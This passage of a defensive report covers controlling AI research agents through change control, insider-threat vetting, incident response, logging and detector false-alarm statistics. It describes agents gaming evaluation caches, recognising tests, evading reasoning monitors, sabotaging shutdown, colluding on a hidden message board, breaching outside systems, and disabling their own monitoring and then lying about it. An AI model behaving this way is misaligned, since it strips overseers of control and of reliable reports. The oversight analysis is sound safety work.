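**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that code meets a specification. For the cache, the specification could state that every reported score comes from running this checkpoint on the current version of this test. The agent's cache violates that specification, so no valid proof could exist. The agent can write the proof, because a small, separate program checks it. But a person has to write the specification or at least understand it thoroughly, since one that omitted the checkpoint's version would allow the same flaw. SP 800-53 covers this approach in SA-17(3), which none of the baselines includes.

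Proofs work well for small programs with exact rules, such as the quota check in front of the job scheduler, but much less well for training code, because nobody can yet write an exact specification for "this change doesn't make the model less honest".

Human approval of large changes may soon become a formality, because agents could write code that no reviewer can follow. The developer can postpone this by limiting the size of critical changes and rejecting any that the reviewer can't explain in their own words. The agent then has to split its work into pieces a person can understand. This slows the agent down, but it still produces small changes far faster than a person does.

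On balance, the best arrangement for this developer is to have a model from a different family review every change, have two people review each critical change, and use proofs for a few small programs that rarely change. A company whose agent submits ten changes a week doesn't need to sort them this way, because a person can read them all.

### Defining the critical set

A change is critical if, on its own, it could give an agent more access, hide what an agent did, put unreviewed code into use, alter what a model learns, or alter what the developer believes about a model. The boundary around the agent's own controls already means that only people should write the first three kinds of change. Those changes still need a second person's approval, because a hurried engineer may paste in the agent's suggestion.

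| Area | Examples | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | access rights, keys, the service that issues identities | people | a second person |
| Logging | which events the system records, how long it keeps them, alert rules | people | a second person |
| Deployment | build scripts, signing rules, the definition of the critical set itself | people | a second person |
| Training | reward code, data filters, the settings of large runs | the agent or people | two people |
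| Evaluation | test questions, scoring, caches, pass marks | the agent or people | two people |

The logging row matters in practice because agents have already weakened their own monitoring. CM-3 requires the organisation to document which types of change it controls, so the definition belongs in that documentation, where an assessor will look for it.

Everything the evaluation suite depends on should count as critical, not just the files in its folder. The agent could have put its cache in a general-purpose library that the suite uses, and a rule covering only the evaluation folder would have missed it. Build tools can list these dependencies, but some libraries are used almost everywhere, so the critical set could quickly cover half the codebase. The developer can avoid this by giving the evaluation suite its own fixed copies of those libraries. The agent can then edit the shared versions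 freely, and only updating the fixed copies counts as a critical change.

A few other things are easy to leave out:

- configuration files, since changing one number can lower a pass mark
- the tests for critical code, because deleting a test weakens the code it protects
- new files, which should count as critical until a person has classified them
- instructions and notes that other agents read before they write code.

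Small edits can add up to a change that no reviewer would have approved all at once. Once a month, a person who didn't review the individual edits should compare the current evaluation and training code with the last version that people reviewed in full.

The developer can test a definition on the past six months of merged changes by counting how many would have needed two approvals. If a third would have, reviewers will soon be skimming, and the developer should divide up the code before adopting the definition. Engineers should also check the changes that caused trouble in those months. If the definition would have treated any of them as routine, it is too narrow.

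## Personnel vetting and insider-threat programmes applied to models

A reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw in the research agent's code usually can't tell whether the agent put it there on purpose. Companies have the same difficulty with employees, so besides checking the work, they try to hire trustworthy people, watch for signs that someone has changed, and take access away from those who abuse it. An insider-threat programme combines these efforts, and parts of it can be adapted to a model.

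### How an insider-threat programme works on people

The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) made insider-threat programmes compulsory for US executive-branch agencies that handle classified information, and these agencies must meet 26 minimum standards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. Control PM-12 in NIST's SP 800-53 extends insider-threat programmes to other organisations, stating that the government standards can also work well outside classified systems.

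A typical programme follows an employee from application to departure:

1. The organisation rates how much damage someone in the post could do (PS-2), then screens the candidate accordingly (PS-3). ISO/IEC 27001 covers screening in control 6.1 and security duties in the employment contract in 6.2.
2. It repeats the checks during employment. The *National Insider Threat Policy* lists foreign travel, financial disclosures and polygraph results among the information to use.
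3. It monitors activity on its networks. Under the national policy, employees with clearances sign an agreement that this activity could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.
4. It intervenes early. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* recommends action when a "person of concern" appears to have the interest, motive and ability to attempt something harmful.
5. It punishes violations, through a formal sanctions process (PS-8) or a disciplinary process (6.4).
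6. It closes accounts and recovers equipment when someone leaves (PS-4). Control 6.5 adds duties that continue after the job ends.

CISA updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026, for the first time in six years. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists features of a good programme, including identifying the most valuable assets, rating the risk from individual insiders and working directly with people who may be moving towards harm. CISA also expects security, IT, human resources, legal and privacy staff to share what they know, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). An AI developer would need to add its alignment researchers to that group, because they are most likely to notice that a model's behaviour has changed.

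The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues adapts government clearances to private AI companies. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the US government's clearance form, and the checks and obligations increase with each level.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
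|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | periodic criminal checks and account audits | confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | deeper checks and closer monitoring | reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | verified interviews with the employee and referees | notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | rules for custodians; restrictions after employment |

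If these levels applied to agents, the research agent's original access to checkpoints and infrastructure files would put it near the top. But most of the obligations at that level would be meaningless for an agent. The draft also calls for rescreening SenL-5 staff every 13 months and SenL-1 staff every 18, and a developer would probably have replaced the model behind the agent before either rescreening was due.

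### The Apollo Research argument for treating models as insiders

In their June 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues argue that insider-risk programmes should cover AI models. They start from the usual definition of insider risk, which requires authorised access and an action that can do damage, whether or not the insider means harm.

Models now have insider access and can take damaging actions. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War has deployed models on classified networks, and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. The memorandum matches behaviours seen in tests to existing insider-risk categories. For example, a model that secretly reports information to outsiders could be committing an unauthorised disclosure, and one that copies out its own weights could be committing theft.

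Most existing definitions refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes based on them may not extend to models. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap. For example, the national policy's definition of an employee extends to any other category of person who acts for an agency, but the word "person" excludes an AI agent that does the same.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest in their memorandum that this gap may make models a greater risk than people, because programmes for people are already running. That is possible, but it depends on how often deployed models misbehave, and they caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. The case for covering models doesn't depend on whether they are the greater risk, since a programme can prepare for a serious risk without knowing whether it exceeds the risk from people.

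Pistillo and colleagues make three recommendations for high-stakes government use:

- test models adversarially in the circumstances where they will work
- monitor them continuously, and report and block misaligned actions promptly
- keep strengthening the controls, so that a model that evades both the tests and the monitoring still can't do harm.

They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and to have procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. These measures would suit private developers too. Stronger controls seem the most dependable part, because they can work even if nobody has detected the misalignment.

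CISA's September guide omits the insider risk from AI systems themselves, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the new AI material as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Security Today describes a somewhat broader section, with warnings about insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Both describe AI as something that people use or attack. The SecureWorld article cites Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, who counts AI agents as insiders. SailPoint sells identity-security software, so Booth has a commercial interest in this wider definition, but the definition is consistent with how companies now use agents.

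### Which parts of the programme carry over

| Function | For an employee | For the research agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the post | possible damage decides the depth of vetting | the same | very well |
| Vetting | background checks and interviews | evaluations before access | partly |
| Continuous checks | periodic rescreening | re-evaluation after each update | partly |
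| Monitoring | records of network activity | records of actions and, where available, reasoning | well, with faster responses |
| Early intervention | support, a warning or different duties | narrower access while engineers investigate | partly |
| Sanctions | dismissal or prosecution | no clear counterpart | poorly |
| Offboarding | closed accounts and returned equipment | revoked credentials and a retired model version | well, with extra steps |

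Rating a position by its risk is the part of personnel vetting that needs the least change to apply to models. The US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that agencies choose the level of vetting by judging how much damage someone in a position could do. A developer can rate an agent's role in the same way before deciding which model should fill it. An agent that only summarises public papers would need much less vetting than one that edits training code, even if both use the same model.

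Vetting is harder to apply to models. Truyo's *PS.L2-3.9.1* reproduces NIST guidance that screening should assess a person's conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability. Engineers can measure the research agent's judgment and reliability on sample tasks and study its conduct in earlier deployments. Integrity is harder to assess, because it includes behaving well when nobody seems to be checking.

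Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) gives a more specific list of behaviours to test for, including disabling oversight, copying out weights, deliberately underperforming, sabotaging a task, gaming a metric, secretly gaining access to a restricted tool and lying about any of these. It also recommends setting expectations before the tests. This is sensible because a developer that has already announced a launch will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

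Apollo Research would then repeat the tests in realistic settings, starting with low stakes and limited permissions. The research agent might begin on a small test cluster with public data, move on to ordinary training code, and only later propose infrastructure edits. If the agent does something worrying, it goes back to controlled testing. Employers use probation in a similar way, and the SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if extra controls are in place.

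**Continuous checks** should mostly happen when the agent changes, like the reviews of its capability profile. The developer should clear a specific combination of weights, instructions and tools, and repeat the evaluations when any of them changes. A small change to the instructions might need only a short standard set of tests, while new weights should need the full set.

An agent can also go wrong between updates, for example after reading notes that earlier runs left in the codebase. Organisations have to catch this through monitoring, which many aren't ready to do. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Illumio, cites a US government bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

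Early intervention works with people partly because a manager can sometimes fix the underlying problem, for example by settling a grievance or moving someone to a less stressful job. An agent has no such circumstances to improve, but engineers can investigate it in ways they couldn't investigate an employee. If the research agent once tried to read a key it didn't need, they can restore the same files and instructions, rerun the situation 1,000 times, and change one detail at a time to find out what prompts the behaviour.

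Retraining the agent until the behaviour stops is a riskier response. It might correct the agent's goal, or only teach the agent to avoid that action in situations that resemble the test. The developer should keep some tests out of the retraining to have a chance of telling which happened.

### Deterrence, loyalty and legal liability

The monitoring agreement that cleared employees sign, like other controls that rely on fear of punishment, has little effect on the research agent. Some weak deterrence may remain, because a misaligned agent might avoid an action if it expects the developer to catch it and stop it from reaching its goal. But that also gives the agent a reason to hide, and if it expects to be replaced soon anyway, it may have little reason to wait.

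Loyalty is also hard to reproduce in a model. An employee may refuse to harm a company because of friendships, gratitude or belief in its work. Training a model to be honest and helpful can have a similar effect when the training succeeds, but the developer can't count on those traits in a misaligned model.

Legal liability stays with people and companies, which gives them some reason to be careful. US rules require each contractor with a security clearance to appoint a cleared employee with the authority to run its insider-threat programme (Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency [DCSA], 2026). A developer could similarly make one senior person responsible for the agent's access, with the power to suspend it even if the research team objects.

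### Retiring an agent safely

When the developer retires the research agent, revoking its credentials may leave other things working. The developer also has to:

- stop the agent's running and queued jobs, and any other agents it started
- revoke keys and accounts created by its code
- remove scheduled tasks and automatic renewals that would restore its access
- give its unfinished changes to a reviewer instead of merging them.

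CISA's 2026 guide emphasises involuntary departures, when a person may be angry and still have access. Security Today reports that the guide recommends coordinating with IT and security staff and removing access according to risk. This advice also applies to an agent. According to Apollo Research, some models have sabotaged their own shutdown mechanisms in tests. The research agent reads tickets and configuration files, so it could find out that it will be retired by reading the plan to replace it. It is safer to revoke its dangerous permissions before putting that plan anywhere it can read.

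Retiring a model is in one way easier than managing an employee's departure. A former engineer remembers valuable techniques and may join a competitor, which is why SenL-5 includes post-employment restrictions. A retired model does nothing unless somebody runs it, so the developer can secure its weights and keep them for investigators.

A retired model's influence can last. The code it wrote is still in use, and its successor may have learned from its outputs or from the same flawed training data. A developer that retires a model for misconduct should check the successor for the same fault before giving it the same job.

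### Why passing the evaluations may not mean much

A background check covers years in which the candidate mostly wasn't trying to impress an investigator, whereas an evaluation puts the model in a situation that the developer built and that the model may recognise as a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

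A good test result is much less informative if the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it did. Suppose engineers run 30,000 independent test tasks and see no misbehaviour. The upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so they can be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, but only if it treats the tests like real work.

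If a misaligned agent recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The last column below assumes 200 copies of the agent, each completing 100 tasks a day.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that provide evidence | Upper limit on misbehaviour | Possible bad tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
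| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| all | 0 | none | unknown |

The developer doesn't know which row applies. If the agent recognises nearly all the tests, running more of the same kind helps little, and making them more realistic usually helps more. Engineers can replay real tickets with the original files and tools, and add an opportunity for misconduct that would plausibly arise in that work. They can also make real work look more like a test, for example by planting similar opportunities in ordinary tasks. An agent that can't tell tests from real work would have to behave well in both.

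A related weakness is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", as Jack Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Employers assume that a person who has been honest in one job will probably be honest in the next, and they are often right. Lindsey's observation suggests that developers should be much more careful about assuming this of a model. For example, a model's good conduct in conversations with customers is weak evidence about how it will behave with access to a job scheduler.

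Because of these problems, evaluations are better at disqualifying a model than at clearing it. The developer learns something important if the research agent tries to disable logging in a realistic test, but should still design its controls as though the agent might do so even if it doesn't try in the test. Apollo Research likewise warns that absence of evidence isn't strict evidence of absence, and recommends testing whether the controls could contain a misaligned model that the evaluations missed.

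### What is easier with a model than with a person

Developers vetting a model have some advantages that no employer vetting staff has. They can copy the model and test the same weights they will deploy. They can also run thousands of trials at once, including situations too dangerous or expensive to stage for people, and run more whenever someone thinks of a new test.

Developers also have much more information about their models than employers have about their staff. Thiergart and colleagues warn that private companies can learn only a limited amount about their staff and may need government help to vet them properly. A developer that trained its own model can have the training data, the earlier checkpoints and a record of every action in deployment. The national policy requires agencies to consult civil-liberties officials about monitoring their employees. Monitoring an agent's own actions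 raises few such privacy concerns, although its logs may contain conversations with staff.

The developer can also examine the model's internals, where interpretability researchers may find signs that it is treating a situation as a test or that its stated reasons aren't the real ones. Apollo Research has called for outside evaluators to get deeper access to models' internals because a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine security assessments. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably enough to certify it, so these methods are best used alongside behavioural tests. A warning from either should be enough to delay giving the model access.

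A company that buys its agent from another developer loses several of these advantages, because it may not be able to inspect the weights or the training data. It can still test the agent on its own systems, but it should probably give the agent less access than it would give an equally capable one it can inspect.

### One fault in every copy

Insider-threat programmes are based on the assumption that dishonest employees are rare and mostly act alone. Pistillo and colleagues list six famous American cases, including Robert Hanssen at the FBI and the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, each involving one employee or contractor. Famous cases aren't a representative sample, but most organisations wouldn't expect to find ten malicious insiders acting independently in the same department.

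Copies of a model differ from employees because they share the same weights, so if one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too. Among 1,000 employees who each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being a threat, there would be one threat on average. With 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of being misaligned, there would probably be no misaligned copies, but there is about a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them are misaligned. These figures are illustrative, and the real chance for a model could be much higher.

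| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of threats | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least ten | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are threats | practically zero | 0.1% |

The averages are identical, but the employer should expect a small problem fairly often, while the developer should expect either no problem or an enormous one. A background check that misses a dishonest applicant lets in one dishonest employee, whereas evaluations that miss a misaligned model let in every copy of it. It therefore makes sense to spend far more on vetting one model than on vetting any one person, but screening each copy separately adds little.

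Human programmes also depend on colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. The national policy requires agencies to train cleared employees to recognise and report it, which works because most of them are honest. Copies of a model that share a goal may have no reason to report one another, so the developer needs reports from people and from models of a different family.

Copies of a model that share a fault may not all act on it at the same time, because they work on different tasks and the fault may appear only in unusual circumstances. After one copy misbehaves, the others can look normal only because they haven't had the same opportunity. The developer should therefore suspend the relevant permissions for every copy until it finds the cause.

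Suspending an agent's access is much easier if the developer has planned for it. An earlier version of the same model may have the same fault, so it is a poor replacement. For work that can't wait, such as security updates, the developer needs people or a separately vetted model from another family ready to take over. Otherwise the developer will be under pressure to restore the agent's access before knowing what went wrong.

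## Monitoring and incident response when the system is the source of the incident

Before anyone suspends the research agent, the security team has to decide that an incident has happened. Security teams make that decision using definitions, logs and alerts that they designed for attacks on their systems. Some of these need changes when the incident comes from a system the company runs itself.

### From target to source

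NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, dates from 2004 and grew out of a 1991 guide, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The current version, SP 800-61r3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, released in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It follows US law in defining an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Events that break the law, security policies or acceptable use rules also count, as do imminent threats of either kind.

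In this definition, the system is mainly what gets harmed. CISA took the same view in its first exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts practised responding to events that endanger an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information on them.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines the opposite case, an "SI control incident", in which the agent is the source of the incident. The agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep people in charge. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no control incident occurred but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

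If the research agent copies a checkpoint to an outside server for a goal of its own, the event fits both definitions, because the company has lost confidential information and its own agent is the source. The spoiled training run is less obvious, because the agent has permission to propose code, an engineer approved the edits, and probably no written rule forbids making a model slightly worse. The new definition still covers this case because it includes the word "implicit".

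Some control incidents fall outside cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples such as moving machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making payments. If the research agent emailed a journalist about an unreleased model, the developer would have an incident to handle even if the agent had not broken into any system.

The definition excludes anything the operator or an adversary directed, including through prompt injection or a backdoor. A team can apply this exclusion only if it knows everything the agent read before acting. It seems best to open each case under both definitions, contain the agent, and choose the label once the evidence has been gathered.

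### The ten practices

The joint document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say companies deploying such agents may use them too. The practices would be relevant to the research agent in either case. Most of them combine familiar security advice with something that has no close counterpart in older guidance.

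| Stage | Practice | Ordinary security | New for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | least privilege, network allowlists, monitored gateways | blocking unmonitored use of the model; limiting communication between agents |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | drills, severity scores, outside auditors | criteria for control incidents and near-misses; leaders accept the risk before a training run |
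| Detect | 3. Monitoring | watching machines and networks | watching the model's reasoning and the software that connects it to its tools |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | protecting logs, testing alarms | treating the agent's text as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs | keeping weights, checkpoints and refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown and clean-up | revoking credentials, rebuilding machines | pausing similar agents |
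| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | clean baselines, patches | making sure that recovery doesn't train the model to misbehave |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | telling organisations whose systems were harmed | sharing transcripts of what the agent did |
| Report | 9. Government | legally required reports | voluntary reports on near-misses and on why the agent acted |
| Report | 10. The public | disclosure where appropriate | little |

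**Prepare.** The agencies print a code beside each item that corresponds to part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general outline of what a security programme should achieve. Eight of the ten items under the first practice have a code. Another item, on an automatically enforced policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios in advance, refers to SP 800-61r3. Only the advice to tell agents clearly what their task includes and forbids has no reference to older guidance.

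The codes make the practices look slightly more conventional than they are. The item on hidden ways for an agent to persist has two codes, yet it specifically covers channels for copying weights or running the model unmonitored, which an ordinary security team wouldn't think to look for. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testers should also search their environments for places where agents could leave notes and collaborate in secret. For the research agent, that means shared folders, code comments and the descriptions of its jobs.

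The agencies recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where a tester that strayed from its task couldn't harm critical systems. This limit is sensible, since an agent testing the research agent's controls could itself cause an incident.

**Detect.** National Law Review lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools), the host machine and the network. Copying a checkpoint should be visible on at least the host machine and the network, as a large file read followed by a large transfer. The spoiled training run would look normal on both. The developer might find a sign of it in the model's reasoning, but otherwise has to examine the code or the trained model.

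The practices also suggest "canaries", decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that canaries can reveal agents with access outside their intended bounds. The research agent reads configuration files, so it might find a list of the decoys there unless people keep it elsewhere.

For incident response, the agencies want automatic shutdown of the affected run and a pause for similar agents. The Vanguard USA adds that the shutdown policy should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour that a monitor has detected. Otherwise the research agent could overload the monitor and keep running unmonitored. SP 800-53 comes close in AU-5, which requires an alert when logging fails and lets the organisation choose a further action, such as pausing the agent. The enhancement AU-5(4) calls for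 a shutdown or reduced operation when logging fails, but none of NIST's baselines includes it.

Investigators should also preserve the weights and the environment. They need the record of the original run, because they can't count on rerunning the agent to see what it did. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs in similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov.

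**Recover.** Before a restart, the developer checks that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. It also checks that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded steps against them, which doesn't require the agent to behave the same way again.

The most unusual recommendation is "training-safe recovery". Unlike a hacked server, a model in training may learn from both the incident and the response. Suppose the research agent's successor finds the answers to a test on another company's machine and receives a high reward. If training resumes from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps what it learned from that reward. Penalising every action that the monitor flagged could teach the model to avoid the monitor rather than the behaviour. National Law Review reports that recovery should avoid both effects. Going back to a checkpoint from before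 the incident and discarding the reward deals with the first, but nobody has an equally simple answer to the second.

Legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA still apply. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA that focus on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened. This is useful because a conventional report on the copied checkpoint would describe the server, the files and the lost data, but include little about what the agent had been asked to do.

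### Logs that the agent doesn't write

Investigators of the research agent can use two kinds of records. The agent and its harness produce a record of its reasoning, its tool calls and its own summary of the work, while the systems that receive its requests keep separate logs. TechRadar recommends relying on the receiving systems' logs because the agent has no part in writing them.

For the copied checkpoint, investigators would need at least these records:

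| Record | Who writes it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Task and instructions | ticket system | what the engineer asked for |
| Everything the agent read | harness, checked against the storage logs | whether an outsider planted an instruction |
| Permission decision, with the policy in force | policy engine | why the system allowed the request |
| File access | storage service | which instance opened which checkpoint |
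| Outbound transfer | network gateway | where the data went, and how much |
| Reasoning and tool calls, including refused ones | harness | what the agent tried, and the reasons it gave |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* similarly recommends recording permission decisions in a policy layer, so that nobody has to rely on the model's account of why it was allowed to do something. It also recommends recording where the agent's inputs came from, including messages from other agents. Without the information in the second row of the table, the developer couldn't tell whether the copy was made without instructions.

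SP 800-53 already has most of the controls for this, though the important ones appear only in the higher baselines. AU-3, which is in all three baselines, requires a record to show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved, but not why it happened. AU-9 protects logs from unauthorised changes. Its enhancement AU-9(2), in the high baseline, requires the organisation to store logs on a physically different system, at a frequency it chooses. The research agent's logs should be stored there continuously.

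AU-9(4), in the moderate and high baselines, lets only a subset of privileged users manage logging. The developer should ensure that nobody in that subset lends an account to an agent. AU-12(1), in the high baseline, combines records from different systems into one trail in time order, which investigators need if 200 instances were running at once. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 covers logging in 8.15, monitoring in 8.16 and the collection of evidence in 5.28, but leaves all these settings to the organisation.

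CISA published a reference architecture for logging in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as summaries. CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not an authoritative record. So if the developer has a model condense each day's logs, the summaries would be easier to search but wouldn't be evidence of what happened.

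To check whether the logs are complete enough, the developer can pick an ordinary task that the agent finished last month and ask an investigator to reconstruct it using only the receiving systems' logs. The investigator then compares the reconstruction with the harness's record. Any step that appears in only one of them is either a logging gap or worth investigating.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than the number of records suggests. At full speed, 200 instances each taking ten actions a second produce about 173 million records a day. At one kilobyte per record, that is 173 gigabytes a day, or 63 terabytes a year. If each instance also writes 100 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token, the text adds only about 2.5 terabytes a year. The files the instances read could take up far more space, but the developer can store one copy of each version and log which version each instance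 opened.

Logs also need to be kept long enough, because some of the 2026 incidents came to light only months later. Help Net Security reports that the US federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. That would have been enough for the delays reported so far, but TechRadar says companies typically keep such logs for only 90 days.

### Why most alerts would be false

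With good logs, a security team still has to decide which actions to investigate. The usual approach is a detector that scores each action and flags suspicious ones, but harmful actions are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly raises false alarms.

Suppose the agent takes a million actions, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

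9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.98%.

About one alert in a hundred is real because harmful actions are so rare. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would increase that share only to 0.99%.

Two hundred instances running at full speed would take just over eight minutes to perform a million actions, so the detector would raise about 174,500 alerts a day. If each alert takes a person five minutes to review, the developer would need around 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for jobs to finish, so the true number of alerts would be lower, but still far more than any security team could review.

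The developer can improve the detector, check its alerts with another one, or watch fewer actions:

| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Second, independent detector checks every alert | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Original detector watches only 1,000 sensitive actions, including eight of the harmful ones | 7.9 | 1 | 89% |

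A second detector may not be the best choice if its mistakes aren't independent of the first's. If it repeats a fifth of the first detector's false alarms, about 200 remain, and only 5% of the alerts are real. Two detectors that run on the same model would be especially likely to share false alarms.

Watching a small number of sensitive actions seems more dependable. Reading a checkpoint, changing an alert rule and contacting a new outside address are rare in honest work, so harmful cases make up a larger share of these actions. This is especially true of decoys, which honest work should hardly ever touch. But the detector ignores the other 999,000 actions, two of which are harmful in this example. If those two are edits that spoil a training run, the developer has to catch them in some other way.

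A misaligned agent may also choose actions that the detector tends to miss. If it takes ten bad actions and the detection rate falls to 50%, five get through, and the alert queue looks almost the same as before. The developer can measure the detection rate only by planting known bad actions and counting how many the detector finds, because a month with few alerts doesn't show that the detector works.

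Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because researchers have so much data to go through. The October guidance cautions against relying on AI systems alone. A model from another family could sort the alerts, and people could investigate those it ranks highest. People should also check a random sample of the alerts it dismisses, or they won't notice if it starts dismissing the wrong ones.

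The response to an alert can vary with the evidence. Stopping an agent automatically after every alert would interrupt about a hundred harmless actions for each harmful one. That could be acceptable if the agent only waits a few seconds while a second check runs. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* argues that even a 98% score is an inference, so some automated responses need other evidence. It describes an automated system that isolated part of a company's network one night. Six hours later, nobody could work out why, because the traffic records and the model's score had expired. The research agent's employer could let a score pause a job but require a matching record from the storage service or gateway before deleting anything. It should also save the evidence behind every automatic pause.

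Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on AI systems after deployment, describe the best practices, validated methods and shared terms for monitoring as nascent. Verma (2026) argued in December, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that developers moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with what models can do.

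### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers got into other organisations' systems. Four of the incidents show how long the facts could take to come out. The dates and delays come from TechRadar and Infosecurity Magazine.

| Developer | What its agents did | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | breached three companies | May | Google confirmed it after about four months |
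| OpenAI | got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare portal and opened non-public files | 18 June | OpenAI told the government after 84 days |
| OpenAI | broke into systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation | July | OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| Anthropic | sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia | 18 July | nobody detected it for 72 days |

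The Medicare agent was researching government spending on medicines when it ran into the restrictions. Services Australia, the affected agency, learned of the breach on 10 September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Pausing one agent would have achieved very little, which is a strong argument for pausing similar agents together.

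Two later cases concern monitoring itself. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's account, given on 20 October, that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied having done so. This incident is the most relevant to the research agent's employer, because its agent also works on the infrastructure that the monitoring depends on.

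AISI had a better result when one of its test agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system and that the team contained the incident within an hour. This is only one case, but it shows that fast detection is possible when someone monitors the network as well as the agent.

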